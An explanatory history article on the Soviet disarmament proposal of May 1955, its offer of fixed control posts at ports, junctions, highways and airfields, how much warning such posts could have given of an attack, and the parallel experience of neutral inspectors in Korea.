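# The Soviet disarmament proposal of May 1955 and its offer of fixed control posts

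## What had blocked the disarmament talks before May 1955?

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union put a disarmament plan before a United Nations subcommittee in London. The plan covered both armies and nuclear weapons, in two stages. It also offered to admit foreign observers to fixed control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could watch for preparations for a surprise attack. Western delegates welcomed the plan, but the talks adjourned eight days later. In September the United States put a reservation on every disarmament position it had taken before that summer, and the plan never led to a treaty.

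By 1955 the great powers had been negotiating about disarmament for almost ten years without result. The military balance explains much of the deadlock. The United States led in nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union in conventional forces (troops, tanks, submarines), so a plan that began with one kind of weapon would first reduce the advantage of the side that led in it. In February 1955 Senator John Bricker, a member of the US Congress's atomic energy committee, told reporters that anyone who took away the weapons in which the Russians came second would also have to cut "the things in which they are out in front", according to *Soviet Arms Plan "Unacceptable"* in the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1955).

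### The Subcommittee

These arguments took place in the Subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. Britain proposed it in April 1954 so that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada could look for a solution in private. The Soviet Union wanted to include China, Czechoslovakia and India. The Commission rejected that by ten votes to one and then created the Subcommittee by nine to one, as its *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) records. This left the Soviet Union as the only non-Western member.

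*The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under contract to the American government, notes that the delegates met in private but knew the verbatim record would eventually be published. Their speeches therefore had to address later readers as well as the other delegates. When the second round of talks opened in London in February 1955, Anthony Nutting spoke for Britain. The card for a United Nations newsreel of the opening, *Sub-Committee on Disarmament Opening Meeting* (1955), also lists Henry Cabot Lodge for the United States, Jules Moch for France and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union.

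### Inspecting a cut and inspecting an arsenal

Both sides said they wanted international control, and both expected an international body, the control organ, to run the inspections, but they had different jobs in mind for it.

Suppose a government promises to scrap a thousand tanks. An inspector can confirm this by counting the wrecks, but the count doesn't show how many tanks the army still has or how many the factories will build next month. To learn that, inspectors have to examine all the arms the state holds, which means searching for things nobody has declared. A secretive government can tolerate the count fairly easily, but the search requires it to let foreigners look around.

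According to US State Department records, American officials told their British colleagues in 1951 that a disarmament programme should start with disclosure and verification. They knew this would be intrusive, and a set of principles from the same year, also in the department's files, called for prompt detection of violations with as little interference as possible in a country's internal life.

Andrei Vyshinsky, who spoke for Moscow at the United Nations, argued in October 1954 that a control organ should have only the powers needed for each stage of disarmament. The UN General Assembly's *Official Records* show that he saw no need for on-site supervision while states were making only the first half of their conventional cuts. The Canadian delegate objected that inspectors would then be checking the figures governments handed in, with no power to investigate. Vyshinsky answered that the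 treaty would settle such questions.

In March 1955 Moscow was asking the five major powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France) to cut their forces by a third. When Western delegates asked what that would do to the Soviet army, the Soviet delegate refused to answer and said his government would supply the information once everyone had signed. Nutting described this exchange to the House of Commons in a statement printed in Hansard (1955), the record of British parliamentary debates. Without a starting figure, the Western delegates could not work out how large the Soviet army would be after the cut.

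### The quarrel over sequence

The older dispute was over whether a ban on nuclear weapons or inspection should come first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own the world's atomic materials and the plants that used them. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, objecting that it intruded on the sovereignty of states and put control in place before any ban.

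Vyshinsky objected to putting inspection first. In 1948, he said, the West had proposed to establish control and only then try to agree on a prohibition. "But suppose we do not reach agreement?" he asked. The Soviet Union would then have opened itself to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs and had no obligation to hurry. He claimed that Moscow had asked only for control and prohibition at the same time.

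Selwyn Lloyd, the British minister of state who reported on the first London talks, made the opposite case to the Commons on 28 June 1954. He argued that a prohibition means little unless inspectors are in position, with the equipment they need, when it takes effect (Hansard, 1954). His account also makes Vyshinsky's "both at once" look less even-handed. The Soviet delegate had demanded an immediate ban on the use of nuclear weapons with no supervision. Only the later steps, the full prohibition and the conventional cuts, were to coincide with the "establishment" of a control organ. Lloyd said the delegate used that word to mean the start of negotiations about the organ's powers. On that reading, the full prohibition would take effect when those negotiations had only just begun.

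### From June 1954 to April 1955

The Subcommittee met nineteen times in London between 13 May and 22 June 1954. On 25 May, the United States submitted a working paper on the rights and powers of control organs. On 11 June, Britain and France submitted a memorandum that tried to avoid the dispute over sequence by dividing the disarmament process into phases.

In the first phase, the control organ would take up its position and states would freeze their military manpower at the level of 31 December 1953. In the second, they would make half the agreed conventional cuts and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. In the third, they would make the remaining cuts and then eliminate their nuclear weapons. The control organ would decide when to move from one phase to the next. Until the process was complete, the five governments would regard the UN Charter as forbidding them to use nuclear weapons except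 in defence against aggression. Lloyd reaffirmed this clause two years later (Hansard, 1956). Moscow wanted a ban on use without the exception for defence. Its delegate called detailed discussion a waste of time until the West accepted such a ban, and the round ended there.

Three months later, on 30 September 1954, Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that the Soviet government would negotiate on the basis of the Anglo-French memorandum after all. Clemens and Griffiths date the shift in Soviet arms control policy from this speech, because in it the Soviet Union dropped its long-standing demand for a nuclear ban regardless of what happened to conventional forces or inspection.

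The Soviet draft had two stages, each lasting six months or a year. In the first, states would make half the agreed cuts in conventional forces under a temporary control commission, and nuclear weapons would stay as they were. In the second, they would complete the cuts and prohibit nuclear weapons, while a permanent control organ replaced the temporary one. Lloyd acknowledged that the draft went further than earlier Soviet plans. The five governments jointly sponsored a resolution at the Assembly, which would have seemed unlikely in June.

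The concession was limited, however. The Australian delegate complained that the temporary commission would still be forming when the cuts began. Vyshinsky replied that states would set it up at the same time as the cuts, over six months or a year, and that it would be at work by the end of that period. Taken literally, this meant the commission might not be ready until the first stage was ending. Lloyd asked whether inspectors would be in place in each country beforehand. Vyshinsky referred him to the future treaty, and the Soviet draft did not mention the matter. According to the UN General Assembly record, Vyshinsky did counter that Moscow would accept the permanent organ from the first day if the nuclear prohibition also began that day.

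New Soviet demands then set the talks back. On 18 February 1955, a week before the Subcommittee was due to resume, the Soviet news agency TASS published a government statement calling for the destruction of all nuclear stocks, a freeze of forces and military budgets at January 1955 levels, and a world disarmament conference. The statement presented these demands as an addition to the proposals of the previous autumn, so it formally withdrew nothing, and it referred to "appropriate international control". But Gromyko insisted that the Subcommittee discuss it first. Nutting reported in Hansard that the Subcommittee spent most of its first three weeks on the destruction of stocks. The Soviet text contained no ban on making new weapons, so a state could have destroyed its stockpile and begun to replace it the next day. The Western delegates offered to accept destroying stocks as one part of a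 complete programme with inspection and a production ban. Gromyko refused and said that governments had to destroy the stocks before the Subcommittee examined anything else.

American officials told the press that the plan would remove the nuclear counterweight to the Soviet army and rule out the rearming of Germany. They said Moscow had spoken of appropriate control before but had never clearly shown that it was willing to admit inspectors.

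On 11 March Gromyko returned to the Anglo-French memorandum, and a week later he tabled a plan that resembled the Western one of 8 March in many ways. Both plans began with a freeze, followed by conventional cuts in two stages. The Western plan would have stopped nuclear production at the end of the first stage and the Soviet plan at the beginning of the second, which is nearly the same moment. Both reserved existing nuclear material for peaceful use. Clemens and Griffiths judge that this common ground was potentially wider than any agreement between East and West since 1945. The mood at the talks was worse than the plans suggest. On 24 March Gromyko gave TASS an interview about the private talks, and Nutting, who accused him of misrepresenting the Western position, replied in public four days later.

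The most substantial Western concession came on 19 April. The two sides still disagreed about when the nuclear ban should begin. Moscow wanted it to start once states had made half their conventional cuts, while the memorandum of June 1954 put it after all of them. Britain and France proposed three-quarters, on condition that the five major powers drastically reduced their forces and that there was a really effective system of inspection. The United States and Canada, the other two Western governments in the talks, withheld their approval until they had seen Moscow's answer. For several weeks, Moscow rejected the proposal. As Nutting later told the Commons (Hansard, 1955), the Soviet delegate maintained that it did not advance the Subcommittee's work and met none of his government's objections to the timing or to the powers of the inspectors.

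### The disputes open in early May 1955

Clemens and Griffiths set out the opposing positions between 8 March and 10 May, and the table follows their comparison.

| Dispute | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Force levels | Ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France | A cut of one third for all five |
| Timing of the nuclear ban | After all the conventional cuts; after three-quarters of them in the Anglo-French offer of 19 April | At the start of the second stage, with half the cuts made |
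| Control organ | One organ, whose powers grow as disarmament proceeds | A temporary organ for conventional cuts, then a permanent one for nuclear disarmament |
| Passage between stages | Inspectors in position before each stage; the next stage depends on the control organ's report; deadlines only tentative | Inspectors take up position as each stage begins; the next stage follows on a fixed schedule of 6 to 12 months |
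| Right of access | Installations that inspectors need to enter for their duties | Establishments "subject to control", which the parties have still to specify |

Governments could bargain over force levels and percentages, as two of them had in April, but it was harder to settle how to move from one stage to the next. Under a fixed schedule, a state that suspected cheating in the first stage would still have to begin the second or break the treaty. If the next stage waited for a favourable report, the control organ could delay the nuclear ban for as long as it remained dissatisfied, and Vyshinsky had earlier feared something similar.

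The Western and Soviet formulas on access were worded similarly but differed on who decided where an inspector could go. The Western text of 21 April promised inspectors "unrestricted access" to "installations and facilities as required by them" for their duties. The Soviet text of 18 March also promised "unrestricted access, within the limits of the supervisory functions they exercise", to all establishments subject to control, but left the parties to specify those establishments. If an inspector heard of an unmarked plant at the end of a railway siding, he could go there under the Western formula if his work required it. Under the Soviet formula he could enter only if the plant was on the list of sites that the treaty opened to him, and a government hiding weapons there would be unlikely to list it.

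Moscow had a reason to want a list even if it had nothing to hide. Inspectors with a general right of entry would learn a great deal about Soviet industry, and Vyshinsky did not trust how others would use that knowledge. He recalled that William Bullitt, a former American ambassador in Moscow, had described a Soviet decision to raise steel output to 60 million tons a year as proof of aggression. Looking back in June, Nutting called the control organ "the nub of the whole question". In its plan of 10 May, Moscow gave way on the issues in the first three rows of the table but not on those in the last two.

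## What did the Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955 offer?

The Soviet delegation submitted a three-part paper in London: a political declaration, a disarmament treaty in two stages, and a statement on international control. The full text is annex 15 of the Subcommittee's second report, which the Disarmament Commission forwarded with the *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (United Nations, 1955).

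Although the Subcommittee met in private, Moscow published the proposal at once. *Zaria Vostoka* (1955), a Communist Party newspaper in Soviet Georgia, printed it on 11 May. The same issue covered Moscow's annulment of its wartime alliance treaties with Britain and France in protest at the rearming of West Germany. In New York the text came out as a twelve-page pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955). The cover carried the words "Strict international control and inspection", but the statement on control inside expressed much more doubt about inspection.

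### The political declaration

The declaration deals more with the Cold War than with weapons. In it Moscow listed the main disputes between East and West and called for their early settlement. It proposed that the four powers with troops in Germany withdraw them, that states close their foreign bases, and that governments negotiate over the Far East and remove barriers to trade and cultural exchange. According to Clemens and Griffiths, Moscow said that settling such disputes would "create the requisite conditions" for states to disarm widely and to let an international body check that they did.

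That wording made control depend on politics. A government that wanted to delay inspection could point to any unsettled issue and say that the conditions did not yet exist, and the German question had remained unsettled through ten years of negotiation. There was also a procedural difficulty, as a spokesman quoted in *Comment on Plan* in the newspaper *Press* (1955) said that some of the proposals, such as the withdrawal of troops from Germany, fell outside the Subcommittee's scope. However, the declaration was easy to separate from the rest, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, left it out when he presented a revised version in July.

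### Force ceilings and dates

Under the treaty, states would freeze their forces and military spending at the level of 1954, the base year the West had asked for. The five major powers would then cut their forces to ceilings that Moscow took from the Western plan. The United States, the Soviet Union and China could each keep 1 to 1.5 million men, and Britain and France 650,000 each.

The Soviet Union led in conventional forces, so the ceilings were a larger concession than its March proposal that all five powers cut their forces by a third. A one-third cut leaves the ratio between two armies unchanged. If one country has 4 million men and its rival has 3 million, the cut leaves them with about 2.7 million and 2 million, and the larger army is still a third bigger. If both must come down to 1.5 million, the country with the larger army loses its lead.

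American negotiators treated the change as lasting. A 1957 memorandum in the State Department records states that the Soviet Union had negotiated since 10 May 1955 on the basis of equal force levels for the two countries. In December 1955 the Yugoslav delegate to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, counted the general acceptance of maximum force levels among the year's positive results (United Nations, *First Committee, 807th Meeting*, 1955).

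Some of the proposal's terms were still unsettled. A range of 1 to 1.5 million would have allowed one army to be 50 percent larger than another. China, which had no seat in the Subcommittee, would have had to accept a ceiling that others had negotiated. The figures covered only five countries, and Moscow wanted a world disarmament conference to settle the limits for all the others early in 1956.

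The proposal set a short timetable, with the first stage in 1956 and the second in 1957. The Soviet plan of March had allowed six to twelve months for each stage. States would make half of their cuts in each year. A country with 4 million men and a ceiling of 1.5 million would have to discharge 2.5 million, including 1.25 million by the end of 1956. It would start the second stage with 2.75 million still in uniform.

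Clemens and Griffiths count the two-year timetable among the proposal's less feasible features, and the dates support their view. Governments would have had less than eight months to turn the proposal into a signed treaty before the first stage began. The world conference would have met only after the five major powers had begun cutting their armies, so those powers would have started without knowing what limits their smaller neighbours would accept.

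### The nuclear ban

Moscow proposed to deal with nuclear weapons in stages, and at the start of the first stage states would promise not to use them. The promise had an exception for defence against aggression, which the Soviet delegate had rejected in June 1954. But a state could rely on the exception only after the UN Security Council agreed that it applied, and any of the five permanent members could veto that decision. If the Soviet army had invaded West Germany, the Soviet delegate could have blocked the decision, and an American nuclear response would then have broken the treaty. Western governments were counting on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army, so they had little reason to like the exception in this form.

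States would stop producing nuclear weapons at the beginning of the second stage. The complete ban would take effect later in 1957, once states had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts. They would then destroy their existing weapons while making the last quarter of the cuts, and finish both within the year. In the example above, the ban begins when the country has discharged 1.875 million men and has 2.125 million left. It discharges the last 625,000 required while the nuclear powers destroy their weapons.

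The Anglo-French offer of 19 April had also placed the ban after three-quarters of the cuts. Clemens and Griffiths write that Moscow adopted the Western position on this point, but the West did not have a single position. The United States and Canada still formally wanted the ban to come after all the cuts, so Moscow had accepted a compromise that Washington had not yet accepted.

### The test-ban clause

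The proposal also included a ban on nuclear tests as one of the first measures of the first stage. No great power had proposed a test ban before. An international commission would supervise the ban and report to the General Assembly.

Moscow did not explain how the commission would detect a test. The clause provided no monitoring stations or instruments, and American officials thought it had no safeguards. The omission was less serious than it would have been for stockpiles, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect. The United States learned of the first Soviet test this way in 1949. In the year after the proposal, Moscow came to deny that a test ban needed any special machinery for inspection.

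President Eisenhower had told reporters in February that he saw nothing to gain from a ban on thermonuclear tests outside a proper disarmament agreement. The test ban proposed in May formally met that condition because it was part of a comprehensive treaty. Clemens and Griffiths nevertheless see the ban and the control posts as the beginnings of a Soviet interest in partial measures, limited steps that governments can take without agreeing on everything else. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this reading in 1959, when he told the General Assembly that the proposals of May 1955 had outlined "a specific scheme for partial measures". His description fits Soviet policy after March 1956 better than the May 1955 text, in which the test ban and the posts were parts of a two-stage treaty and Moscow did not yet offer either separately.

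### Why Moscow argued against wider inspection

Before describing any inspectors, the statement on control argued against relying on them. Its political argument was that states did not trust one another and could not yet let foreigners into the factories and other facilities on which their security depended. Vyshinsky had made a similar point in 1954, when he complained about how an American diplomat had read Soviet plans for steel.

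The other part was technical and would have remained even if every government had opened its factories. According to the statement, "there are possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading the inspectors and "organizing the clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons". An agreement that supposedly authorised such control would "create a false sense of security". States that kept the treaty would relax while an aggressor could secretly build up a stock of bombs.

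Two problems lie behind this Soviet admission, which Western delegates found so striking. A state might make new weapons in a plant that inspectors don't know about, which is the case the quoted words describe. It might also have a hidden stockpile made before controls began. Then there is no secret plant to find, and inspectors can only compare what the state declares with what its plants ought to have produced over the years. If the production records account for enough material for a thousand bombs, with an error of 5 per cent, fifty bombs could be missing without anyone being able to prove it.

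Clemens and Griffiths take the admission to cover stockpiles as well, and they conclude that it ended Soviet demands for a simple ban without inspection. It certainly undermined Moscow's position in February, when Gromyko had insisted on priority for the TASS statement. That statement called for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, a freeze of forces and budgets, and a world conference. By the reasoning of the May proposal, a dishonest government could have destroyed half its bombs under that plan, hidden the rest and announced that it had complied.

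The same admission gave Moscow an argument against the Western plan. If inspectors cannot be sure of finding a hidden bomb, thorough inspection exposes a country's industry to foreigners without making anyone safe. Bulganin drew this conclusion on 11 May in a speech to the Warsaw conference that founded the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance with eastern European countries. "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control," he said. He meant that inspectors could work in a country without learning what its government was determined to hide.

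His argument is strong against complacency about inspection but weaker in support of the Soviet plan, which still called for complete nuclear disarmament by the end of 1957. If states can evade any control and make bombs secretly, a state that destroys its last bomb is at the mercy of one that has kept some. Clemens and Griffiths call this an inner contradiction of the proposal.

They find two Soviet attempts to get around it. The political declaration was meant to improve relations between states, which would give them less reason to cheat, and the control posts would make it harder to prepare an attack unseen. On their reading, Moscow was implying, though it never spelled this out, that confidence would grow until states either allowed unrestricted inspection or, more probably, no longer felt a need for it.

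This is a reasonable reply to the political half of the proposal's own case, because a government that has stopped fearing its neighbours may well open its factories to them. It is a much weaker reply to the technical half, because good relations would not help an inspector find a hidden bomb unless the government decided to show it to him. They might make the remaining risk tolerable, but only if the West trusted Soviet intentions, which it had refused to do since the Baruch Plan.

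### What the control organ could do in 1956

Moscow reasoned that distrust ruled out inspection of industry at first, so it proposed to start by watching the movement of armed forces. During the first stage, the control organ would set up posts in the states concerned, on both sides, "at large ports, at railway junctions, on main motor highways, and in aerodromes". Observers would guard against a surprise attack by looking out for dangerous concentrations of land, air or naval forces.

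The Soviet Union argued for these locations on the grounds that a country cannot start a major war without first assembling large formations and their equipment, which have to pass through the main centres of transport. This reasoning may not have applied to an attack by nuclear bombers.

The choice of locations also fitted the Soviet complaint about distrust, because observers at the posts would learn something about where an army was going but much less about the industry behind it. An observer at a railway junction might see forty trainloads of tanks moving west in a week and have good reason to report it. But he would not have entered the factory that built the tanks, so he would know little about its methods or capacity.

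The offer was still new for Moscow, because it named kinds of places on Soviet territory where foreigners could be stationed. But the clause did not specify how many posts there would be, who would choose which junctions had them, or whether observers could open sealed wagons or only count them. A government could have complied with many well-placed posts, or with a few at stations its army seldom used.

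The posts would have done little to verify disarmament. An observer at a port can report that a division has left, but he cannot tell whether the government has discharged 1.25 million men or moved some of them out of sight. To check the cuts themselves, the control organ could, in the first stage, require states to supply information about their reductions and examine the records of their military budgets. Budget records are harder to falsify than a single declaration, because a government still has to feed and pay any troops it secretly keeps. But a state that writes its own accounts can hide a great deal in them, and inspectors had no right in 1956 to enter barracks or depots and count what was there.

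This left much of the Canadian objection of 1954 unanswered. For the first half of the conventional cuts, the control organ would have worked mainly from figures that governments gave it. Moscow had accepted the Western demand for a single organ whose powers would grow, but those powers would still have been slight in the first year.

### Inspectors in 1957

The second stage went considerably further, with the control organ keeping its own international staff of inspectors permanently in every country that signed the treaty. Within the limits of their functions, the inspectors would have access at all times to all "objects of control", meaning the sites that the treaty opened to them.

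Clemens and Griffiths find that the Soviet position on the right of access did not change on 10 May, so the parties still faced the old problem of deciding which sites to list. Moscow could hardly claim that the list would be complete, because it had warned in its statement on control that secret manufacture was possible.

The timetable made the task harder still, since inspectors would take up position only as each stage began. In January 1957, newly arrived inspectors would have had to confirm that plants they had never visited had stopped nuclear production that month. By December, they would have had to confirm that every nuclear weapon was gone.

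They also could not ask for more time, because Moscow kept its fixed schedule. If the control organ had spent 1956 asking for figures on the Soviet army and received evasive answers, the second stage would still have begun on time, and the nuclear powers would have had to stop making nuclear weapons.

### Terms the West was bound to dislike

The Soviet Union also attached conditions that had little to do with inspection. States would have to close all their bases on foreign soil during 1956 and 1957, after agreeing which to close in the first stage. This would have weakened the United States much more than the Soviet Union, because American bombers depended on airfields in allied countries to reach Soviet targets, while Soviet forces could reach western Europe overland. Closing the bases in the same two years as the conventional cuts would have removed much of the American military presence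 in Europe when the control organ was only starting its work.

The control organ could report a violation, but any measures to prevent or suppress it would need the Security Council's approval. The Soviet Union could therefore have vetoed action against itself, as could the United States, Britain and France. The treaty would thus have offered no collective remedy against any of the three nuclear powers of 1955 (Britain had tested its first bomb in 1952). In practice, a government that caught one of them cheating would have had to leave the treaty and rearm.

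The table sets out what Moscow took over from the West on 10 May, what it held back, and what it added.

| | Subject | Term in the May proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Western positions accepted** | Force levels | 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 for Britain and France |
| | Base year for the freeze | 1954 |
| | Timing of the nuclear ban | After three-quarters of the conventional cuts, as Britain and France had offered |
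| | Control organ | A single organ with growing powers |
| **Western positions held back** | Arrival of inspectors | As each stage begins, not before it |
| | Passage to the second stage | On a fixed date, whatever the control organ reports |
| | Right of access | Only to objects of control, which the parties have still to specify |
| **Terms the West was bound to dislike** | Overseas bases | All closed in 1956 and 1957 |
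| | Nuclear weapons in self-defence | Only after a Security Council decision |
| | Violations | Action only through the Security Council, subject to the veto |
| | Forces of other countries | Left to a world conference early in 1956 |

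## Could fixed control posts have given warning of an attack?

Moscow's argument for the posts depended on how armies travel. An army attacking from deep inside its own country moves mostly by rail, because tanks break down on long road marches and a division cannot fight for long on the fuel and shells it carries. Railways carried more than 85 percent of Soviet freight before the Second World War, according to a history of Soviet transport in the CIA's files (1978). In 1940 the main lines from the interior could take 692 trains in each direction as far as the old western border, but only 444 between there and the new one. Trains bound for Germany also had to stop where the wider Soviet track met Polish or German track, so that crews could move the load to other wagons or change the wagons' wheels.

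An observer at a bottleneck of this kind could look for signs of an attack without knowing anyone's plans. He could count trains and watch for tanks on flat wagons, long strings of fuel wagons, and passenger services cut from the timetable to clear the line. He would need to know what ordinary traffic looked like, though, since any large army moves some equipment by rail every week.

Calling up reservists would have added to the signs. In the 1980s many Soviet divisions had only a small part of their manpower in peacetime, and the CIA (1983) believed that mobilisation in such units would be intense and easy to detect. But American analysts had satellites by then. Observers at a junction in 1956 would have seen only the part of a mobilisation that passed through it.

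### A worked example

How much warning this would have given depends on a few quantities, which this example takes from other armies and other decades. Russian Defense Policy, a blog about the Russian military, gives a figure of 78 rail cars for a motorised rifle battalion of 550 soldiers and 120 vehicles. It also cites an estimate of 1,254 cars in 22 trainloads for a Russian exercise in Belarus in 2017, or 57 cars per train. If a division has 12,100 soldiers, the equivalent of 22 such battalions, it needs 1,716 cars, or about 30 trains. If fuel and ammunition take ten more trains, the total is 40.

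The wartime American manual *Handbook on German Military Forces*, on the website Lone Sentry, gives the capacity of a double-track line as 30 military trains a day in each direction, and that of a single-track line as ten. An attacker bringing up 20 divisions on three double-track lines would have to run 800 trains at 90 a day, which would take nine days. With two more days to unload and move into position, he could attack at the end of the eleventh day.

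Suppose there is a control post on each line. The observers normally count five military trains a day, they raise the alarm after two consecutive days with more than ten, and their report takes another day to reach foreign capitals. The alarm then arrives at the end of the third day, eight days before the attack. That is enough time to disperse aircraft, begin calling up reserves and demand an explanation.

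The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Days of rail traffic | Earliest attack | Warning from the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | End of day 11 | 8 days |
| Half the divisions are already at the front | 5 | End of day 7 | 4 days |
| The attacker uses ten lines, all with posts | 3 | End of day 5 | 2 days |
| All the trains use one line that has no post | 27 | End of day 29 | None |
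| Two extra trains a day on each of the three lines | 134 | End of day 136 | None |

The second row is probably closer to the real problem than the first. The Soviet Union kept large forces in East Germany in 1955. A generation later, the CIA (1982) counted 30 tank and motorised rifle divisions in the Soviet groups of forces and found that all had their full equipment and needed no reservists. Divisions like these can attack without passing through any junction in Russia. Observers in East Germany might see them leave their barracks, but that would give only hours of warning.

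In the last two rows the attacker escapes notice, but the build-up takes longer. Sending everything along one unwatched line triples the time needed, and moving forces in numbers small enough to look like normal traffic takes more than four months. A patient government might accept either delay, particularly if it could say the troops on the frontier were there for a summer exercise.

A duty to announce troop movements in advance, which the Soviet clause on control posts did not include, would have closed much of this gap. Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, was working on such a rule that May. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records his explanation that states would report flights, troop movements and submarine activity beforehand, so anything inspectors found unannounced would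 be a very good indication of hostile intentions. Under that rule, the first unannounced tank train would be a violation, and the observers in the example would detect the four-month buildup on its second day without having to judge what was normal.

### Bombers, missiles and bombs

Some of the posts were to be at airfields, but an observer there could give much less warning than one at a junction. Bombers already stand at their bases with crews nearby. At 800 kilometres an hour, they cover 2,000 kilometres in two and a half hours, and a take-off for an exercise looks much like a take-off for war. Some preparations, such as an unusual number of aircraft fuelling at once, might let the observer give warning a little earlier. He would also have to be at the right airfield and have a working line to his own government.

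Missiles make the problem worse, because they can be launched from places with no traffic to watch. They mattered little in May 1955 but became very important soon afterwards. In August 1958 American officials and officers, preparing for technical talks with Soviet experts, studied how far inspection could protect against surprise attack. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), chaired by the chemist George Kistiakowsky, concluded that observation and reporting alone gave "very inadequate protection against massive surprise attack", above all by missiles. The group thought safety depended more on limiting forces and on protecting one's own bombers and missiles, so that an attacker would gain little by striking first.

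The group still thought that inspectors could help guard against a local or conventional attack and make an accidental war less likely, and it found no minimum below which observation had no value. This describes fairly well what Moscow's posts could have offered, but those dangers were a small and shrinking part of what frightened governments in 1955.

The posts would not have helped find hidden stockpiles either. A stored bomb creates no traffic for inspectors to notice, and a bomb being moved fits in an ordinary lorry. The Western plans had the same weakness. Percy Spender, the Australian delegate, told the General Assembly's First Committee in December 1955 that no known method of inspection could establish past nuclear production, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955).

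### The Western objection, and the view from the air

Clemens and Griffiths report that at the Geneva summit of July 1955, the Western heads of government said little in reply to Moscow about the posts except that static ones could not guard against surprise attack. Soviet delegates maintained that posts on the ground were enough to detect a concentration of troops and arms. Anthony Nutting disagreed in the First Committee on 7 December. He added that even if the Soviet claim were true, nobody could guarantee that a nation was reducing its forces "by having control inspectors at railway stations". He said inspectors had to enter barracks, depots and arms factories to do that.

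This second complaint, that the posts could not verify disarmament, was right about the first stage of the Soviet plan. The Soviet claim that the posts would warn of a surprise attack was defensible for an army coming by rail from the interior, but wrong for bombers or for divisions already at the front. Spender said more exactly that forces might still concentrate during the first stage without the control organ knowing, as happens in the last two rows of the table.

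Some Western officials took the posts more seriously than the speeches suggest. In August 1955 the N.Z. Press Association's *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control* reported that Washington appeared to have similar ideas about ground check points, as part of an "alarm system".

According to an American chronology in an online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, Eisenhower proposed his own remedy, an exchange of military blueprints and mutual aerial photography later known as Open Skies, on the same day in July that Premier Bulganin repeated the offer of control posts. The two leaders presented their proposals as rivals, but aerial photography and control posts serve different technical purposes.

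Aerial photographs cover a large area and can reveal an undeclared airfield, a new railway siding or a field full of tanks. They can also show whether a railway line bypasses a control post. But each photograph records only one moment and cannot show what is under a roof, and in 1955 aerial photography needed daylight and a clear sky. An observer at a junction can keep watch at night and in fog, and from a few metres away can tell a fuel train from a grain train, but he cannot see what happens 50 kilometres away.

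In the worked example, the nine-day rush could fall in a week of low cloud, when observers at the posts would still detect it but aircraft could not photograph it. The four-month trickle gets past the posts, but it leaves 20 divisions camped near the frontier, where a photograph taken on any clear day would show them. To deceive both, an attacker has to move slowly enough to escape the observers' notice and then hide the assembled force from the cameras, which is very hard to do with several thousand tanks. By March 1956 the United States was proposing combined air and ground inspection, according to another part of the chronology held by ICAAD.

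Combining fixed posts with aerial inspection would still not reveal a hidden bomb. The Harvard Crimson's *Disarming Proposal*, a student newspaper article from November 1955, argued against Eisenhower's plan that aircraft could show that Russia was not massing for an attack but could never discover a secret nuclear stockpile. It also warned that constant watching would make both militaries nervous. The working group of 1958 took nearly the opposite view, that more knowledge of the other side would make a hasty counterattack less likely. Either could be right, and much would depend on whether observers had agreed in advance what counted as normal.

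### Ten ports in Korea

When Moscow made its offer, foreign inspectors were already stationed at named transport points in Korea under the armistice of 27 July 1953, which both blocs had accepted. The armistice prohibited either side from reinforcing its troops or weapons. Each side could rotate up to 35,000 soldiers a month, man for man, and replace worn-out weapons piece for piece, but only through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South.

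*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes the work of the inspectors, who belonged to a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission of four countries. The United Nations Command, which led the American, South Korean and allied forces, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Koreans and Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission had 20 inspection teams, ten stationed at the ports of entry and ten mobile, ready to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Each team had four officers, two from each pair of countries.

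In North Korea the fixed teams saw almost nothing. They had to give two hours' notice of an inspection, could inspect only the transports that the authorities had announced, and could not examine original documents. At Manpo, a railway station near the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. This agreement is weak evidence of honesty, because the North Koreans chose both the figures and the trains. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited the border town of Sinuiju that November with a party of about 30. They found boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another.

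The mobile teams were supposed to make up for the limited reach of the fixed ones, but the commission's divided membership hindered them. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members resisted and delayed. When a team finally went, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked to see the flight log to find out whether the fighters at the base had been there since the war, but the base commander refused. The inspectors could not tell from looking at an aircraft when it had arrived. The four countries could not agree on a joint report.

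Things went better at first in the South, where the teams watched and reported massive troop rotations, although Grafström found the UN Command careless with its paperwork. From April 1954 the southern side imposed much the same restrictions as the North. The South Korean government had disliked the commission from the start, and around New Year 1955 its chief of police told Polish and Czechoslovak members that he could not guarantee their safety.

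The larger weakness was that the commission's inspectors covered too few places. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote of strong evidence that the North brought in weapons and aircraft at places other than the designated ports. Lee had worked for one of the parties, but the Western governments made the same charge in a note of May 1956, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956). They added that Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction had kept the commission from investigating it. *Time*, in *The End of 13D*, reported that the northern side was soon building new railway track. Grafström had thought in 1953 that effective control would need a hundred or so sites on both sides instead of five.

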